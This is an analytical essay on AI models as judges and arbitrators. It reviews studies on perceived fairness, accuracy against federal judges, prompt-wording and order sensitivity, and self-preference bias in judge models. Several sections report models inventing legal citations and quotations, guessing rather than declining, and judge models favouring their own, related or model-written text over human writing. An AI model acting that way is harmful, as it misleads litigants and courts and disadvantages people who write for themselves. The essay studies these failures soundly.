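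Huq's reply works against Kerr and Mathen, but it doesn't address whether deciders should be subject to the law they apply. Citizens might want this of their judges, as they do of their legislators, even if outsiders could write better opinions. In practice, human deciders are not all equally exposed to the law. A wealthy judge will probably never face eviction, and an arbitrator may live in another country. The argument from exposure is therefore much stronger for decisions that affect a whole society, including the decider, than for a private dispute about shelves. Huq considers broader worries about the concentration of power, but he doubts that individuals could do much about it by separately demanding human decisions.

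### How fair people find human and machine judges

Chen and colleagues ran two experiments on how Americans react to AI judges. In the first, in September 2020, 1,710 people each read a story about John Smith, who wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudged lens, bail on a drug charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. He lost in every version. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether people could follow how the decision was reached. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

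The algorithm scored 0.47 points lower than the human on average. The gap was 0.35 points for the camera and 0.56 for the sentence, though the difference between these two gaps could be due to chance. In March 2021 the researchers repeated the bail version with 5,086 people and found a gap of 0.58 points. A hearing and a decision that people could follow each raised the score by about 0.3 points, and neither effect differed clearly between humans and algorithms.

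An algorithm with both features therefore scored about as well as a human with neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". Offsetting wouldn't close the gap where human judges already hold hearings and explain their decisions, but it matters for offices that decide on paper. An exploratory analysis suggested that people marked the algorithm down more because they doubted its accuracy and thoroughness than because they thought it hadn't given John a voice. They had these doubts even though the story described both deciders as highly competent. If this is right, proof of accuracy could persuade many of them.

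In another experiment, reported in *Ruled by Robots* (2024), over 60% of participants chose an algorithm over a human to decide how to redistribute money, yet participants rated the humans' decisions more favourably. Their ratings depended mainly on how much money they got and on their ideas of fairness.

All these participants were in online experiments, and none had a home or business at stake. Chen and colleagues' experiments also predate ChatGPT, so participants had to imagine an algorithm that could listen to John. Familiarity might make people more accepting. Volokh gives the example of in vitro fertilization, which 26% of Americans approved of in 1969 and 60% in 1978. But people who have seen chatbots invent facts might equally become more suspicious.

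A procedure can also feel fair without being fair. The hearing in the experiment raised the algorithm's fairness score even though John still lost, and a company could get the same benefit by letting customers speak into a microphone and discarding the recording. An accurate and impartial model could also feel unfair to people who distrust machines. Felt fairness can't show that a procedure is good, but it still matters, partly because evidence suggests that people more readily obey decisions they consider fair, although Huq notes that researchers have challenged this evidence. Felt fairness is therefore a reason to explain a good procedure well.

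### A perfect score, an invoice and a presidency

Suppose independent tests show that a model decides 99% of cases correctly and the best human judge decides 95%. In 10,000 small invoice disputes, the model would make 100 mistakes and the human 500. If the joiner and the café owner both agreed to use the model, a rule that forced them to pay for a human would be hard to justify. They could explain themselves in writing and get a reasoned answer within a day. Neither could expect mercy from an arbitrator anyway, and a mistake would cost one of them $4,800. Each should have the right to a human decision and be free to waive it.

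The case for the model is also fairly strong with patents. Most patents go to companies, which have no dignity at stake, and the competitors whom a bad patent would bind don't get a hearing from a human examiner either. If a patent office kept human examiners who were less accurate than the model because applicants preferred them, it would be unfair to those competitors, who would be bound by more bad patents.

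Now suppose a presidential election depends on one state, where the leading candidate is 500 votes ahead. Officials have set aside 3,000 mail ballots with illegible postmarks. The law requires voters to mail their ballots by election day but doesn't specify how they can prove they did. The same model rules that the ballots don't count, which decides the presidency.

The model's 99% record is much less reassuring in a presidential election. Voters on the losing side can't tell whether the ruling is one of its mistakes, and presidential elections are too few for the errors to average out. These voters also couldn't rule out tampering, which people would have the strongest motive to attempt in this case, and they couldn't check the ruling themselves as they could a count of paper ballots. A mistake would affect hundreds of millions of people who had never agreed to use the model.

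Human judges have a poor record in such cases too. In *Bush v. Gore* (2000), the US Supreme Court voted five to four to stop Florida's recount with George W. Bush 537 votes ahead, and many Americans thought the majority had helped its own party. A judge with no party would be more useful here than in an invoice dispute. Yet Al Gore conceded the next day. He said he strongly disagreed with the decision, but he accepted the Court's authority to end the dispute. A model might gain that kind of authority over many years, but it couldn't gain it just by passing an accuracy test.

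The justices would also live under the president their ruling put in office, so the argument from shared exposure is strongest here. Volokh himself would let a human council, chosen for qualities such as wisdom and statesmanship, review the most controversial constitutional decisions. His examples include abortion and gun rights, and a disputed presidential election seems at least as suitable for human review. The court could still publish the model's analysis of the postmarks and explain any disagreement with it, which would make a partisan ruling harder to disguise.

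## How accurate and consistent model rulings are

Researchers can measure how often a model is correct only if they independently know the right result in every test case, and in law people often disagree about what that result is. Researchers therefore use three measures. Agreement is the share of cases in which a model reaches the same result as human deciders. Correctness is the share in which it reaches the right result. Consistency is how often the result stays the same when something irrelevant changes, such as the wording of the instructions or the order of the parties' arguments.

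A model can be consistent without being accurate. An arbitrator model that always ruled for whoever sent the invoice would be perfectly consistent, but the café owner would lose to the joiner even if she had clearly reported the crooked shelf. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) asked 15 older models whether insurance policies covered various losses, and some behaved much like this. With the simplest form of the question, three of them gave the same answer in all 138 cases. Forcing a model to be consistent can also reduce its agreement with people. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that judge models' ratings matched human judgments less well when random sampling was turned off to get the same rating every time.

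### What agreement with past decisions shows

Agreement with past decisions is the easiest measure to collect because an institution already has those decisions on file. Suppose a model agrees with 90 of 100 past yes-or-no decisions, and 85 of the 100 were right. The model's accuracy could be anywhere from 75% to 95%, depending on how many of the 10 decisions it disagreed with were wrong.

The answer depends on the ten disagreements. On a yes-or-no question, when two deciders disagree, exactly one of them is right. If the humans were wrong in all ten cases, the model corrected ten of their 15 mistakes and repeated the other five, so it was right 95 times. If the humans were right in all ten, the model repeated all 15 of their mistakes and added ten of its own, so it was right only 75 times. More generally, if the humans were right in c of the ten disagreements, the number of cases the model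 got right is

(85 − c) + (10 − c) = 95 − 2c

The first bracket counts the correct human decisions that the model repeated, and the second counts the mistakes it avoided. If the model disagreed with the humans at random, c would average 8.5 and the model would be right about 78% of the time.

The model is more accurate than the humans only if it is right in more than half of their disagreements. If they disagree on ten of 100 files, an institution can find out which is more accurate by sending only those ten to a panel of experts who don't know which rulings came from the model. This wouldn't show how accurate either is overall, because the panel would never see the cases in which both made the same mistake.

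Training the model to agree more often wouldn't solve this problem. A model that agreed with all 100 decisions would be right in 85 of them, because it would also copy the 15 mistakes.

### Models and federal judges on the same case

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a case that 61 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. In the case, a woman is severely injured in a car her friend is driving, and a court values her pain and other non-economic losses at $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law has no cap. The judge has to decide only which state's law applies.

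In half of the versions, the court sits in Wyoming, which has a clear rule of applying the law of the place where the accident happened. In the other half, it sits in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The designers took that to be the state where both friends lived. They also swapped the roles of Kansas and Nebraska and varied whether the injured woman or the driver was more sympathetic, which gave eight versions.

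GPT-5 decided each version 25 times and reached the designers' answer in all 200 runs. The judges reached it about half the time. Posner and Saran also tested several other models:

| Decider | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
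| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

GPT-4.1 always applied the law of the friends' home state, wherever the court sat. Its rulings were therefore all correct in South Dakota and all wrong in Wyoming, which gave it a score close to what random guessing would produce.

The perfect scores are weaker evidence than 200 correct rulings on different cases would be, because they come from eight versions of one case. The human judges also had only 50 minutes and no clerks. Still, the best models in the table date from 2025, and stronger ones have since come out.

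Only 31% of the judges applied the cap, although 46% would have if they had all followed the law. The gap was eight percentage points under Wyoming's rule and 17 under South Dakota's vaguer standard. Posner and Saran suggest that many judges thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman full compensation, and that the vaguer standard gave them more room to award it.

They also doubt that the South Dakota standard has only one right answer. One judge chose Kansas law because the accident, the car rental and the woman's medical treatment were all in Kansas, which seems a defensible reading. If so, the judges made fewer mistakes than the table implies, and part of GPT-5's perfect score measures agreement with the experiment's designers rather than correctness. But this can't explain all the judges' mistakes. When Wyoming's clear rule required them to cap a sympathetic woman's damages, only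 about a third did so, although the sample was small, with fewer than eight judges on average reading each version.

Posner and Saran's earlier paper, *Judge AI*, used a much longer file, an appeal by a general convicted of aiding war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. Thirty-one federal judges and 91 law students had decided the same appeal in earlier experiments. Some read a precedent that supported the conviction, and others read one that supported reversing it. In some versions the general regretted the violence, and in others he publicly ridiculed the tribunal, a difference that had no bearing on the legal question.

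When the precedent supported convicting the remorseful general, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while only about 40% of the judges did. GPT-4o had to work from summaries of the longest documents, but Gemini 3 Pro, which could read the whole file, also followed the precedent regardless of the general's remorse. Three of the judges gave reasons that supported the opposite result from the one they chose, which GPT-4o never did.

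### Whether strict rule-following is a merit

Posner and Saran don't treat these results as a clear victory for the models. Legal realists argue that judges depart from the letter of the law for moral and practical reasons, and that this may help the law develop and keep public support. On this view, GPT-5's perfect score is a cause for concern. *Judge AI* adds that the models decided more like the students than like the professional judges, and few people would want a student to decide their case. A *Washington Post* column about the paper, excerpted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, concluded that the result shows the judges' fallibility, their superior wisdom, or perhaps both.

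Formalists, who want judges to apply the law as it stands, can reply that a judge who avoids a damages cap because she dislikes it is overruling an elected legislature. Departures from the law can also be harsh. *Judge AI* discusses a study of bail in New York, where the law required judges to consider only whether a defendant might flee, but many also considered how serious the crime was. According to the study, following a program that predicted the risk of flight could have cut jailing by 41.9% without increasing crime.

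The comparison with students is weaker than it looks. Students may be poor judges because they have never questioned a witness or run a trial, but the experiment tested neither skill. Following precedent isn't a fault just because students also do it, and some of the professional judges' departures from precedent don't look wise. For example, they upheld the remorseful general's conviction more often when the precedent supported reversal than when it supported conviction. Neither the law nor sympathy for the general easily explains that result, though it may be due to chance in a small sample.

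The judges also never mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. A party can't answer a consideration that the judge doesn't disclose, so this kind of discretion conflicts with Fuller's guarantee of a hearing even when it produces a fair result. If a judge openly wrote that the cap was unjust, the other side could at least appeal that reasoning.

How much discretion is desirable also depends on the decision. Officials who certify elections have almost none, and the law requires them to be strict. Two building firms that negotiated a deadline probably want an arbitrator to enforce it. The café owner's email is different because, under contract law, its meaning generally depends on what a reasonable person would have understood, which may differ from its literal wording. If any competent joiner would have realized that the shelf was crooked, a model that ruled against the owner because she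 never wrote "defect" would be making a legal mistake.

None of these experiments tested whether a model can establish the facts, because the researchers supplied them. Paar (2026) argues that models lack the social skills to establish facts, and also the skills to assess them legally and justify a decision. The experiments are some evidence against the last two claims, but not the first. A model that only reads documents can't notice a witness hesitating or ask the joiner what he thought the email meant.

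### Contracts with a hidden answer

Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, took real contracts, hid a term that the parties had negotiated, and asked readers to work out what it provided. The right answer therefore came from the contract rather than from judges or professors. In one contract, a talent agency had arranged a concert for a rapper. The hidden clause let the agency keep its commission if the concert didn't take place, unless the agency's gross negligence was to blame. Readers saw the rest of the contract and a story in which the rapper slipped and fell shortly before the concert, then chose among four answers about the commission.

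Ordinary readers recovered the hidden terms about half the time, twice the rate expected from guessing. Law students did slightly better, lawyers were right 59% of the time, and models 88%. The models also did well on more than a hundred other contracts.

These are better evidence that a model is correct than agreement with judges is, because the parties themselves wrote the answer. But Arbel and Hoffman attribute about two-thirds of the models' success to general expectations about what such contracts contain, and only one-third to the language of the particular contract. The models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal, but only about 60% accurate when the parties had agreed to something unusual. They still beat every human group on the unusual terms, but a party who had bargained for an exception would have good reason to worry that the model would apply the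 standard term instead.

The experiment also leaves out many of the hardest disputes. Arbel and Hoffman acknowledge that it provides little evidence about cases in which the parties disagreed about a term or deliberately left it out. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) had argued that no experiment could show whether a model's legal interpretations are correct, because legal meaning has no accessible answer key. Hiding a written term provides an answer key for that task, but not for the dispute over the café owner's email, where both sides know the words and disagree about their legal effect.

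*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) argues that judges who ask a chatbot what a word ordinarily means are assuming there is one correct answer. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three Thai bar examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 exam answers. Where the grading rules were silent on a point, the examiners split between two coherent readings, but 22 of the models graded in or near line with the majority's reading. Scoring the models against the majority would make them look accurate and hide that the other reading was also reasonable.

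### Repeated runs, wording and order

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested models on split federal appeals and found that the models sometimes chose different winners on different runs. Their results also show that a model can be relatively consistent and still often disagree with the court. Claude 3.5 was the most consistent of their three main models, but it matched the court's result only 53% of the time, compared with 54% for GPT-4o and 46% for Gemini 1.5. Scores near 50% are not surprising, because the researchers had told another model to present both sides' arguments with equal strength. The models agreed with one another much more often, in 70% to 79% of comparisons.

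Rewording a judge model's instructions can also change its rulings, even when the meaning stays the same. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) gave judge models paraphrased instructions and found that their verdicts varied more than those of the study's human annotators. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 judge models and separated the effect of rewording from ordinary variation between runs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judge models answered ten questions 20 times under each of two sets of instructions. Verdicts were generally less consistent under the second set, especially on questions that were already close.

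Those three papers studied models that evaluate other models' output. The legal evidence on how wording affects models' answers mostly concerns older models. Jonathan Choi's *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*, due for publication in 2027, used 2,000 paraphrases of each of five legal questions. According to Purushothama and colleagues, Choi found that several models' answers changed considerably with the wording.

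Purushothama and colleagues used fewer wordings but far more cases. In one case, a contractor's insurance covers injury claims from his "landscaping" work. He installs an in-ground trampoline, a child hurts herself on it, and her parents sue him. The researchers used nine wordings to ask whether the policy covered him, for example putting "no" before "yes" or asking if the model agreed that he was covered. They tested 15 models on 138 cases, and all nine wordings produced the same verdict in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and case. GPT-4 was the most consistent model, giving the same verdict for at least eight wordings in about half of the cases.

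This test was probably too harsh. One wording asked whether the model disagreed with the statement that the contractor was not covered, which would confuse many people. The researchers measured the probability of the first token of each answer, so the models could not reason before answering. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and found that much of their apparent sensitivity came from rigid scoring methods like this. But the scoring and the double negatives may not explain all of the inconsistency. When Purushothama and colleagues set aside the four most disruptive wordings, the other five still produced a unanimous verdict in only a third of the cases.

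GPT-5 did much better on the car accident case, following the law every time, even when Posner and Saran told it that it was taking part in an experiment and instructed it to consider sympathy. GPT-4o had been easier to influence in the war-crimes appeal. The general's character began to affect its answers when Posner and Saran asked it to evaluate the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar instead of deciding the appeal as a judge. Newer models may be steadier, but the car accident case also has a fairly clear legal answer, which could explain the difference.

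The order of the material can also affect a ruling. *JudgeSense* reports that judge models tend to favour whichever option they see first, and Arbel and Hoffman shuffled their multiple-choice answers because models can prefer certain positions. The joiner might therefore gain an advantage just because claimants' arguments come first in the file. An institution could reduce this risk by running every file in both orders and under several wordings. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* found that combining verdicts from several wordings made the result much more robust. A more consistent result can still be wrong, as GPT-4.1's rulings in Wyoming were.

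### Invented authorities

Legal citations follow a regular pattern of names, numbers and dates, so a model that writes one token at a time can easily produce a citation that looks real. Nothing in this basic process checks whether the case exists. Training can make the problem worse if models are graded on tests that give points for right answers and none for "I don't know", because guessing will then score higher than not guessing.

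*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl and colleagues, 2024) found that early models gave false information in response to 58% to 88% of legal queries, as cited in *Judge AI*. The models also often accepted false premises. If someone asked why a judge had dissented when she had joined the majority, a model might invent reasons for the dissent. The models were poor at predicting when they would make such mistakes.

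Recent models answer far more factual questions correctly, but many still guess. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often a model guesses when it can't answer a factual question correctly. In November 2026, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, it reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In October, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, it reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

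Each rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, not among all questions. If a model answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, a rate of 59% would mean that it answered about 24 of the other 40 wrongly and declined to answer the other 16. The test isn't confined to law, so the rates don't show how often these models would invent a legal case. But the large differences between models suggest that an institution choosing one should consider how often it declines to answer instead of giving a wrong answer, as well as how often it answers correctly.

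Errors of this kind have appeared in court rulings as well as in the Quebec arbitration award. In July 2025, two US federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out serious mistakes. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey had issued an opinion with invented quotations. An order by Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi named people who were not parties to the case and quoted words that did not appear in the state law at issue. In letters released that October, the judges said an intern had used ChatGPT for research and a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft. Both drafts had gone out before the usual checks.

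An institution can prevent many such errors with retrieval, in which software searches a library of genuine cases and statutes and adds the relevant passages to the model's input. After the model writes its ruling, an ordinary program can check that every cited case is in the library and that every quotation matches its source, which would have caught the false quotations in New Jersey.

GPT-5's performance suggests why it helps to give a model the relevant text. The model was reliable when it could read the answer in the file, and much less so when it had to rely on its training. Posner and Saran gave it the full text of every authority the parties cited, and they found no invented material in its rulings. But when they asked it which academic study the materials came from, it repeatedly failed to identify the study and several times confidently credited the law professor Cass Sunstein,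 who hadn't written it.

A model can retrieve a real case and still misapply it. A ruling against the café owner could quote a real decision accurately but overlook that the customer in that case had waited six months to complain. The software might also miss a decisive precedent in her favour, just as it might miss the key document in a patent search.

The library can also be out of date. Kansas still capped damages when the federal judges took part in the car accident experiment, but the state's Supreme Court struck down the cap in 2019. Posner and Saran kept the old materials so that they could compare GPT-5 with the judges. When they asked the model whether Kansas had a cap, it answered yes, consistent with those materials and correct for the experiment. In a real court with the same outdated library, a model could cite only genuine sources and still cut an injured woman's damages by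 $500,000 under a rule that no longer exists.

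## When a model judges text written by a model

An old legal rule forbids people from judging their own case. In *Dimes v. Grand Junction Canal* (1852), the House of Lords set aside Lord Chancellor Cottenham's ruling in favour of a canal company because he owned shares in it. Nobody suggested that the shares had influenced him. The rule applies without proof of bias because the losing side could never be sure that the judge was unbiased.

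A language model may well have to judge its own writing. If the joiner drafts his brief with Claude and the arbitration institution also uses Claude to decide cases, the judge model reads text that it could have written. The copy that judges has no memory of helping the joiner, but it has the same weights and so the same habits of wording and argument. A human lawyer who had written one side's brief could not judge the case.

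The text may come from the judge itself or from a related model, such as another version from the same company or a smaller model trained on the judge's output. It may also come from an unrelated model that wrote one side's brief while the other side wrote its own. In all these cases, the danger is that the judge favors certain kinds of writing. The company that provides the judge may also be a party to the dispute or stand to gain from the result, which is closer to Cottenham's position.

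### Measuring self-preference

A judge model that ranks its own text first may be right to do so. To find out whether it is biased, researchers need a trusted rating of the same texts, for example from experts or from a computer test that a text either passes or fails. Self-preference is the amount by which the judge overrates its own text, minus the amount by which it overrates everyone else's. Here is an invented example with marks out of ten:

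| Text | Judge's rating | Trusted rating | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's own | 8.2 | 7.6 | 0.6 |
| Other authors' | 7.5 | 7.4 | 0.1 |

The judge overrates its own text by 0.6 and other text by 0.1, so its bias toward its own text is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Subtracting the 0.1 accounts for judges that are generous to everyone. The judge also puts its own text 0.7 ahead of the others when the correct lead is 0.2, which gives the same difference of 0.5. With this bias, the judge would prefer its own brief by 0.2 even if the opponent's brief should have won by 0.3.

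How often a judge picks its own text can be a very misleading measure of its bias toward itself. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from American doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing who wrote them. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer above 99.4% of the competing ones, but its answers also came out clearly best when all eight judges' rankings were averaged, and it ranked them only about one place too high. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answers below most of the competing ones, but still slightly higher than the other judges did.

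Each of the eight models ranked its own answers higher than the other seven did on average. The mean gap was 1.22 places and GPT-5.6 Sol's was almost three, which are large effects in a list of eight. The other models' average served as the trusted rating because a blinded review by physicians was still incomplete. Any preference shared by all eight models would cancel out, so this method can detect a model favouring its own answers but not a general preference among models for model-written text.

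### Deserved and undeserved self-preference

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) drew wide attention to the subject. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had models compare summaries of news articles, and models that were better at recognizing their own summaries also favoured them more. This suggested that a judge model might reward a text because it recognized the text as its own. But there is no agreed right answer to which summary is better, so the models might have favoured their own summaries because those were better.

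Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, avoided this problem by using mathematics, factual questions and computer code, where they could check the answers. When strong models preferred their own answers, those answers were usually correct. On maths problems where exactly one of two answers was right, Qwen2.5-72B was correct about 97% of the time when it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong, it chose that answer 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because its own answer was seldom the wrong one. The 86% figure would matter most to a party facing a bad argument written by the same model that is judging the case.

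Even that may not be self-preference, because a model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to recognize the solution, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same problem. If the judge simply couldn't recognize the correct answer, it should have favoured the other model's mistake about as often as its own.

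Roytburg and colleagues reran experiments from four earlier papers, including the two above, and found that this control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average. About half of the results were no longer statistically significant. For news summaries the effect reversed, and GPT-4 was less likely to favour its own inferior summary than another model's. That reversal is less certain than the rest, because GPT-5, a later model from the same company, decided which summaries were inferior. Larger models still tended to show some real bias. On maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B favoured its own wrong answers 20 percentage points more than other models' wrong answers, although the comparison covered only 20 problems.

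A model judge may rule wrongly because it is confused or because it is biased, and the remedy depends on the cause. If the judge is confused, the institution needs a more capable model. A judge from another company would help only with the errors caused by bias.

Precise criteria don't reliably remove a model's bias toward its own text. Legal tests often come down to yes-or-no questions, such as whether an old bracket has a level indicator, and these may seem less open to bias than an overall mark. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked 12 models whether pieces of code would pass particular tests, then ran the tests to check. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass failing code when it had written the code itself as when an unrelated model had. Within groups of code of similar difficulty, the ratio was lower,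 but it was still between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups.

GPT-5's ratio of 20 is less serious than it sounds, because 97% of its verdicts were right overall and such errors must have been rare. It was also an outlier, since most of the other models had ratios between 1 and 2 and a few showed no self-preference. Judges showed less bias when they applied yes-or-no criteria than when they chose between two texts. On medical conversations, where many criteria were subjective, GPT-5 gave itself a relative bonus of about 4 points out of 100, and the small Gemma 3 4B gave itself almost 11. Bias was greater on criteria about communication than on criteria about accuracy.

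Some models are biased against their own answers. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, gave 20 models pairs of answers that two other models had rated as almost equally good. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer regardless of the order in which the pair was shown 74% of the time, compared with 43% for similar answers by other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19% of the time, compared with 42% for others' answers. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured those of other models and three were close to neutral.

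A judge that undervalues its own writing is unfair too, since it would rate the joiner's brief lower merely because he had drafted it with Claude. The bias may also change between versions. Ansari and colleagues found that the newer Claude Sonnet 5 mildly favours its own answers, although they used different questions and a different measure. An institution therefore has to test the exact model it plans to use and retest it after each update.

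### Relatives and students

Part of the bias seems to come from familiarity. The token probabilities that a language model uses to write can also measure how predictable it finds text it didn't write. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied four families of open models, and no judge saw its own text. On average, the judges gave each token a probability of about 50% when the writer was a model from the same family, and about 25% when it was a model from outside it.

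The judges also favoured texts written by models from their own family. To separate this bias from differences in quality, Awuni and colleagues compared the support a family's texts got from that family's judge with the support the same texts got from the other three. Support from the related judge was between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points higher. Accounting for predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. This is consistent with the idea that judges rate texts more highly because they are familiar, but it doesn't prove that predictability causes the bias.

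These were fairly old models, and the family effect was small compared with the effect of order. Swapping the two texts reversed the winner in 55% of pairs.

Models can also become related through training. A company that wants a cheap drafting model may train it on thousands of answers from a stronger one, and the student picks up some of the teacher's style. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) give that name to the bias that results when the teacher, or a model related to it, later judges the student. They trained copies of two small models, each on 30,000 answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3, then had the teachers judge the students.

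With GPT-4o and Gemini as the judges, each gave its own student a win rate 24% to 28% above the two judges' average for that student. With GPT-4o and Llama, the difference was close to zero. The bias toward a judge's own student grew with the share of training text that came from the teacher, and was largest for the smallest students.

In an arbitration, both sides might be unaware of such a connection. The joiner could buy a drafting tool from a small legal software company without learning that the company had trained it on GPT-4o's answers. Most companies don't disclose their training data, and the arbitration institution could not easily trace a brief back to the judge's model family.

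### Model-written text against human writing

Writing her own brief may be a bigger problem for the café owner than any of these. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI-AI Bias*, asked models to choose between products, and between academic papers, based on descriptions written by humans or by GPT models. The models mostly chose the option that a GPT model had described. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed the data and found no detectable extra preference for the judge's own model. In that experiment, the human writers were at a disadvantage whichever model judged them.

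An experiment on job applications supports the same conclusion. Xu, Li and Jiang, in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, used 2,245 résumés that people wrote before chatbots were common. Several models wrote a new opening summary for each résumé from the rest of its contents, so the candidate's qualifications stayed the same. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human-written one.

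After adjustments for length, tone, grammar and similar features, the larger models still preferred their own summaries by 67 to 82 percentage points. GPT-4o was at the top of that range, so it would choose its own summary about 91% of the time and an equally good human one about 9%. The adjustments can't capture everything that makes writing good, so some of this gap may exist because the models' summaries were better. But in a smaller check with human readers, the models chose their own summaries even when the readers thought the human one was better.

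Between models, the pattern was much weaker and less regular. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. This again suggests that much apparent self-preference is a preference for model-written text in general, including the judge's own.

The bias also affected simulated hiring, where four of ten applicants got an interview. Candidates who had used the judge's model to write were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote for themselves, depending on the occupation. The gaps were largest in sales and accounting.

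Xu and colleagues tested models from 2024. Ansari and colleagues tested newer models, which still favoured their own answers. Their experiment included no human answers, so it can't show whether newer models also undervalue human writing.

### The joiner's brief and his patent application

Suppose the joiner has a model write his brief on the crooked shelf, and the café owner writes hers herself. His is well organized and answers every point she might raise. Hers is two angry paragraphs, but it includes the decisive fact that he had told her on the phone he would "come and fix it". A judge model with the preference that Xu and colleagues measured might underrate her case because of how she writes.

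His brief may also benefit from being longer. In the medical experiment by Ansari and colleagues, answers twice as long ranked 1.3 places higher out of eight. Longer answers may have been more complete, so the difference may not all be bias. But a model can write ten more pages in a minute, while the café owner would need another evening. A strict page limit would be a simple precaution.

The effect is probably smaller in arbitration than in hiring, because an arbitrator has to decide questions such as whether an email reported a defect, not which summary reads better. When the rule and the facts are clear, the quality of the briefs should hardly matter. GPT-5 was not swayed by a sympathetic plaintiff in Posner and Saran's car accident case, and it might not be swayed by elegant prose either. But disputes that reach an arbitrator are often unclear, and style can matter most when the arguments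 are nearly balanced.

Good writing can also sway human arbitrators. People with lawyers have always had an advantage over people without them, partly because their briefs are better written. To show that a judge model makes this worse, researchers would have to compare how much models and human arbitrators favour the better-written brief.

The café owner could also get help from a chatbot, perhaps for free, which might narrow the gap between her and a joiner with a lawyer. When Xu and colleagues had models only polish the human summaries, most judges still strongly preferred the polished versions, so she wouldn't need the chatbot to write everything. But she would then be using one model to improve her chances with another, and the chatbot might edit out the phone call or cite a legal authority that doesn't exist. It would be better if she could tell her story in her own words without being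 penalized.

A patent application raises different problems because the examiner doesn't choose between two competing texts. If a model drafts the application for the joiner's bracket, a judge model has to test it against the 1998 patent and the 2009 catalogue, both written by people, and check that the description is complete.

Pombal and colleagues' experiment on code is the closest parallel to patent examination, since it also tested whether a text meets a fixed requirement. If the model that drafted the application left out how the hinge carries the weight of a loaded shelf, the same model may fill in the missing step when it examines the description and fail to detect the omission. Taste could matter more when the joiner replies to a rejection, because the reply is meant to persuade. A fluent explanation of why nobody would have combined the bracket with a curtain rail might seem stronger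 than it is.

A wrongly granted patent harms competitors who aren't there to object, whereas the café owner can at least complain if she thinks a slick brief swayed the arbitrator.

None of these experiments used legal briefs or patent applications, so the size of the effect in either setting is unknown. An institution could easily measure it by taking a few hundred decided files and having a model rewrite one side's brief without changing its facts, authorities or arguments. Lawyers would check that the substance was the same. The judge model would then decide each case once with the original brief and once with the rewritten one, and the institution would repeat the test for the other side. If rewriting changed the winner more often than running the same file twice did, the judge model would be responding to style. A patent office could do the same with applications from before 2022, which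 almost certainly had human authors.

### Remedies and their limits

Replacing the judge with a model from another family should help when the judge's own model wrote the joiner's brief. Pombal and colleagues also tried a panel of five models from different families that decided by majority. The panel showed less self-preference than its individual members and was at least as accurate, but some bias remained. Most of the improvement came from including accurate judges, and family diversity contributed less.

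If everyone knows that an institution uses Claude, lawyers will draft with Claude or test their drafts on it. The institution could instead license several models and pick one at random after both sides have filed. Neither side could then tailor its brief to the model that would judge it, although the parties might feel that too much depended on the draw.

Neither measure helps the café owner much, because judges from every model family may favor model-written text. Models from different companies also make some of the same mistakes, which limits how much a mixed panel can correct.

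Xu and colleagues reported a more impressive result for voting. When they added two small models with little self-preference to the panel, the preference for GPT-4o's summaries over human ones fell from 82 to 30 percentage points. But randomness could explain much of the drop. If the two small models had chosen at random, they would have agreed half the time and settled the outcome by chance, leaving GPT-4o to decide the other half. That alone would have cut the bias to 41 points, but parties wouldn't welcome a reduction achieved by deciding half the cases at random.

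Hiding which model wrote a text barely changes the judges' bias. Ansari and colleagues found an average bias of 1.24 places when the models' names were hidden and 1.15 when they were shown, on the same 200 questions. The judges were presumably responding to the writing itself.

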